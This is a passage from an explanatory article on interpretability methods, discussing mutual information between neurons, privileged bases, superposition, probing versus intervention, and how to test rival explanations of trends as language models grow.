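Gated neurons can also be rescaled by negative numbers. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that any rescaling of a gated neuron can be done by rescaling the weights of its ungated factor. Reversing the sign of both those weights and the neuron's output weights flips the sign of its activation but leaves the layer's output unchanged. The sign of a correlation between two gated neurons is therefore arbitrary, but flipping it doesn't change their mutual information.

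Researchers call axes with this special status a privileged basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested where the status comes from by using activation functions that act along other axes. After training, activations clustered around those new axes instead of the neurons. But *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) tested whether later layers could learn to undo a random rotation, and concludes that the basis matters but no single basis is necessary to reach the same accuracy. The mutual information between neurons is therefore a real property of a trained network, but another network could do the same task with different values.

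The axes of the residual stream are less arbitrary in practice than in theory. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates and found that 20 to 60 of them took extreme values in a typical layer. If the axes were arbitrary, each feature should spread over many coordinates, and the values in one vector should look roughly Gaussian. The actual values had much heavier tails, which disappeared after a random rotation.

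The model doesn't need these special axes to perform well. When Elhage and colleagues trained models with random rotations built in between the residual stream and the layers, performance was essentially unchanged. They suspected that the axes came from Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a small model with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, and the special axes did not appear. Dependence between residual-stream coordinates can therefore partly reflect the training algorithm. Repeating a measurement after several random rotations would show how much of a trend depends on the axes.

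### Falling information and specialisation

If each neuron responds to something narrow that few other neurons detect, its activation reveals little about theirs. Voita and colleagues found that larger OPT models have more neurons that each detect a single word. Two such neurons that detect different words share almost no information. Growing specialisation should therefore lower mutual information, but so should dilution, dead neurons and rarer activation. Even after correcting for those, greater width alone can reduce the information neurons share.

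The reason is geometric. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, start from a limit on how far apart vectors can point. Among ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap, measured as the absolute cosine between two vectors, is at least

√[ (ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)) ]

For 50,000 vectors, this limit is 0.036 in 768 dimensions and 0.013 in 5,120. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, its square is close to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. The paper then examined the vectors that the final layer uses to score tokens in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Their average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/m.

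If trained neurons' input weights followed the same pattern, the earlier calculation for untrained networks would still apply, and doubling the width would halve average mutual information without making any neuron more selective. A steeper fall, or one that also appears between models of equal width, would be better evidence of specialisation. The pattern has not been tested in neurons, and Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements support an interpretation of only the final layer.

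Width could also explain a link between specialisation and performance. Liu, Liu and Gore fitted the size-dependent part of prediction error to a power of width and found an exponent of −0.91, close to the −1 their theory predicts. Falling mutual information and better predictions could therefore both result from greater width, without either causing the other.

### How superposition changes pairwise information

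Superposition can push mutual information in either direction. Suppose dates, names and questions each appear at 10% of tokens, independently of one another. Two neurons are on whenever any feature they carry is present:

| Neuron A carries | Neuron B carries | Shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Names | 0 bits |
| Dates and questions | Names and questions | 0.13 bits |
| Questions | Questions | 0.47 bits |

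Suppose a network starts with one neuron that responds to dates and another that responds to names. If both come to respond to questions as well, their mutual information rises from 0 to 0.13 bits. If the network instead starts with two neurons that respond to questions, and one comes to respond to dates as well and the other to names, their mutual information falls from 0.47 to the same 0.13 bits. The final value doesn't show which change took place.

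In a trained network, which features share neurons also depends on which ones occur together. When features tended to occur together, the small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* represented them at right angles if there was enough room. With less room, the networks placed them close together, and with even less, they kept only a combination of them. When features rarely occurred together, the networks tended to let them interfere, especially by pointing them in opposite directions.

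*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) found a similar arrangement in networks trained to encode which words appear in passages of internet text. Words that occur together had similar directions, so their interference helped the network recover them. The arrangement was more common in networks trained with weight decay. Two models of the same size could therefore differ in mutual information because of a training setting such as weight decay.

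Measuring superposition directly would help to test this explanation. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find features and calculates

ψ = e^H(p) / N

where p describes how activity is distributed over the learned features, H(p) is its entropy in nats, and N is the number of neurons. If activity is spread evenly over 4,000 features in a layer of 1,000 neurons, ψ is 4. If ψ stayed constant across model sizes while mutual information fell, a change in the amount of superposition would be a less likely cause.

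A researcher could also measure mutual information between learned features, which may show a different trend than neurons do. In the toy models of *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), learned features matched the true features more closely than neurons did, and the gap was wider in larger models.

### Shared information and shared concepts

Riemenschneider and Frank treat mutual information between a concept's representations in two languages as a sign that the model shares the representation. They also counted shared neurons directly and found that about a sixth of the 500 neurons most selective for a concept in one language were also among the top 500 in another, far more than two random sets would normally share. Their strongest evidence for a shared concept is the Spanish-to-English intervention described earlier, because mutual information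 doesn't identify what two representations have in common.

Two neurons can share most of their information while detecting different things. Suppose 10% of texts are French, and accented letters appear in 80% of French texts and 1% of the others. A neuron that detects French and a neuron that detects accents then share 0.29 bits, two thirds of the maximum possible. Testing both neurons on accented Spanish or unaccented French would reveal the difference.

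Probes raise the same problem. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe trained to predict parts of speech from activations may instead detect how common a word is, since the two are correlated. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a probe for grammatical categories succeeds because the model represents individual words. It proposes instead predicting the activations from several candidate properties at once, to compare how much each contributes.

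Low similarity can also be misleading. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026), packing more features into fewer neurons distorts standard measures of similarity between networks, even when both networks contain the same recoverable features. The paper offers this as an explanation for the lower similarity measured in smaller models. If similarity rises with model size, larger models may therefore share more concepts, or the same concepts may be easier to detect.

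### Information that is present, usable and used

If a later layer is to use a property of the text, the information has to reach it first. Let T be the property, L the state of a layer and Y the model's output. We can split the information that L and Y together contain about T in two ways:

I(T;L) + I(T;Y|L) = I(T;Y) + I(T;L|Y)

The output depends on the text only through L, so I(T;Y|L) is zero. The last term cannot be negative, which gives the data-processing inequality:

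I(T;Y) ≤ I(T;L)

Processing can therefore lose information about the text but never add any, as long as L includes every position that later layers can read. The vector at a single token can still gain information, because attention brings it in from other positions.

The inequality limits how much the output can reveal, but a layer may contain far more. *What do your logits know?* (2026) summarises earlier probing research, which found information in the residual stream that the next-token predictions don't show. The extra information might be useful for later tokens, or the model might never use it.

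Some information is also too hard to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original text, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. They therefore define information relative to a set V of allowed readers. A reader f predicts probabilities for T from X, and

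H_V(T|X) = lowest average of −log₂ f(T given X) for any reader in V

I_V(X→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|X)

where H_V(T) is the same quantity when the readers don't see X. If V contains every possible reader, this equals mutual information. If the readers are linear with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it is proportional to R², the share of variance explained. Unlike mutual information, it can differ by direction, since predicting T from X may be easy when predicting X from T is hard.

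Usable information can increase from layer to layer. In the earlier agreement example, the neurons for plural subjects and plural verbs together contain 1 bit about errors, but a linear reader can use none of it. If the next layer has a neuron for agreement errors, the same reader can use all of it. The network has made the information easier to read without adding any information about the text.

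Larger models might therefore make more information usable without containing more information. Testing this with linear probes requires probes that are comparable across models. A probe on a 5,120-dimensional vector has more weights to fit than one on a 512-dimensional vector, so it could do better just because the vector is longer. Projecting every model's activations to the same number of dimensions would control for this, although the projection could discard more information from the wider models.

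### Testing whether a model uses what it contains

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib et al., 2026) tests models on a simple memory task. A prompt assigns one of about 50 words to a first label, adds filler text, assigns a different one to a second label, adds more filler, and asks for the first word. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the correct word above the other candidates in 25.5% of trials. In the trials where it gave a wrong candidate, a linear probe on the last layer identified the correct word 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

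The probe was right in only 8.3% of these trials when it read a middle layer. The text hadn't changed, so later layers must have either brought the information to the final position through attention or made it easier to read.

Karim and colleagues convert the accuracies to information with Fano's inequality. For M equally likely answers and an error rate of ε,

information ≥ log M − h(ε) − ε log(M − 1)

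where h(ε) is the entropy of being right or wrong. This gives at least 0.45 nats for the model's choices and about 2.32 nats for the probe. They call the second value a proxy, because the probe saw only trials in which the model was wrong.

The gap between these two values doesn't prove that the output lost information, because the first is only a lower bound. A model that replaced each correct word with a different one by a fixed one-to-one rule, such as always answering "banana" for "apple", would have an accuracy of zero, but its output would contain complete information about the correct word. In this task, the model more likely names a recent word unrelated to the correct one. Calculating the mutual information between correct and chosen words directly, over the same trials for the model and the probe, would show whether the output lost information.

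We can know that information reaches the output without knowing which units carry it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the learned features that a truth probe reads with those that affect the answer. They asked Gemma 2 9B to respond falsely to factual statements. The 200 features most aligned with the probe and the 200 with the largest estimated effect on the answer had only 22 in common, though this is more than the 2 or so expected by chance.

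They then removed features and counted how often the answer switched between "true" and "false". Removing features from both lists changed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. This shows that a probe can rely on a feature that has little effect on the model's answers. The large effect of the shared features is less surprising, because the researchers had selected them partly by their estimated effect. On data not used in the selection, the difference was smaller, at 12.2% compared with 8.5%.

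*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In middle layers, replacing the parts of the representation that correspond to objects changed the prediction, even though a probe could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the prediction. A rise or fall in readable information with model size therefore doesn't establish whether the model's use of that information has risen.

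### What mutual information can establish

Mutual information detects nonlinear relationships that correlation misses, and rescaling a neuron or flipping its sign doesn't change it. If the mutual information between neurons is reliably higher than in a shuffled control, we can reject any theory in which those neurons are independent. The capacity model that Dravid and colleagues propose, for example, treats different features as uncorrelated. Strong dependence between neurons that isolate different features would show where that simplification fails.

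The data-processing inequality also makes low values informative. If a group of neurons contains no information about a token's position, later layers cannot recover the position from that group, however they process it. The measurement must cover the whole group, because measuring neurons singly or in pairs can miss synergy. The conclusion applies only to the kind of text tested.

Pairwise dependence can also explain much of the activity of individual neurons. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, used the mouse recording of 1,485 neurons described earlier and predicted each neuron's activity from its separate relationships with other neurons, with no terms for combinations. For the median neuron, 15 well-chosen inputs explained half the variability, and 214 explained over 90%. The models also predicted 99.85% of the correlations among three neurons to within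 experimental error. They would fail completely on an exclusive-or pattern, but such patterns seem to be rare in this recording. Lynn cautions that the relationships may come from shared influences, including unrecorded neurons, rather than connections between the neurons. Nobody has established whether neurons in language models are equally predictable from pairs.

Measurements of information can also narrow the search for places to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared probes with interventions in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. A probe that read the whole vector could distinguish spatial from logical problems in every layer, so it did not help choose a layer. A probe restricted to one direction worked well in layers 0 to 15, which narrowed the search but did not identify layer 5, where intervening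 along that direction had its largest effect. In a second model, BAGEL, intervening along one direction had no effect, even though probes could distinguish the two kinds of problem in some layers.

### Modules defined by low mutual information

Some interpretability researchers have proposed, in online discussions, defining modules by mutual information. They would split a network into parts that exchange little information, so that a person could understand one part without understanding the others. One proposed score is the average exchange over many possible splits, divided by the exchange for the split with the least. If the average is 10 bits and the lowest is 2, the score is 5.

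The proposers recognised that ordinary mutual information doesn't measure exchange. For example, a network might count the ducks and the shadows in a picture through two separate computations. If ducks cast many of the shadows, the two counts are related, so the parts would have mutual information without communicating. The proposers therefore suggested setting the activations of one part independently of the input and measuring how the other responds, as in the intervention on A and B. They had tried this only on a simple thought experiment.

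One commenter asked how to estimate the distribution of activations, which is hard when there are many neurons. The proposers replied that activations have a distribution only relative to a set of inputs. They planned to count how often each value occurs on the training data, because the network developed on that data. They also doubted whether single neurons were the right building blocks, because many are polysemantic, and considered using directions in activation space instead.

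The score would also need a penalty for very small parts. A division that separates one dead neuron from the rest involves no exchange, so the lowest value is zero and the score becomes infinite. The proposers planned to weight small parts differently but hadn't chosen a formula.

A second proposal is to train a network to predict the activations of some neurons from those of others, and to use its prediction error to estimate the mutual information between the two sets. Researchers could then sort neurons into a hierarchy of groups, and even train a model to keep the groups separate. Someone replied by asking what anyone would learn from the result. Suppose half of a layer explains 40% of the variance in the other half, and larger predictors raise this towards 55%. We couldn't tell from those figures alone what either half does.

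That example also shows that the method measures usable information, since the result depends on the predictor. Training a model to reduce the score could therefore make the relationship harder for the predictor to find without weakening it. Even if the true mutual information between two groups were zero, they might not be functionally separate. The neurons for plural subjects and plural verbs share no information in the balanced test set, but a later neuron needs both to detect an agreement error. Low mutual information is useful for finding candidate modules, provided that researchers then test them by intervention.

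### Rival explanations and tests

| Pattern as models grow | Tempting conclusion | Rival explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons share more information | More coordination | They follow a common input more closely | Set earlier neurons at random and measure later ones; ablate neurons in the same layer together |
| Neurons share less information | More specialisation | Greater width or rarer activation | Compare models of equal width, normalise by entropy and measure selectivity directly |
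| Information between neurons changes in either direction | Neurons have different roles | More or fewer features share each neuron | Estimate features per neuron and repeat the measurement on learned features |
| Information between residual-stream coordinates changes | Coordinates have different roles | Variance is more or less uneven across directions | Repeat after several random rotations |
| Two representations share more information | A shared concept | Two different properties occur together | Use text that separates the properties, then activate one representation and check the output |
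| A probe finds more information in a layer | The layer contains more | The same information is easier to read, or the probe has more inputs | Compare simple and complex probes on equal numbers of dimensions |
| A layer contains more information about a property | The model uses it more | Later layers ignore it | Remove the information and measure the output |
| Two groups share little information | Separate modules | Later layers combine them | Ablate each group alone and both together |
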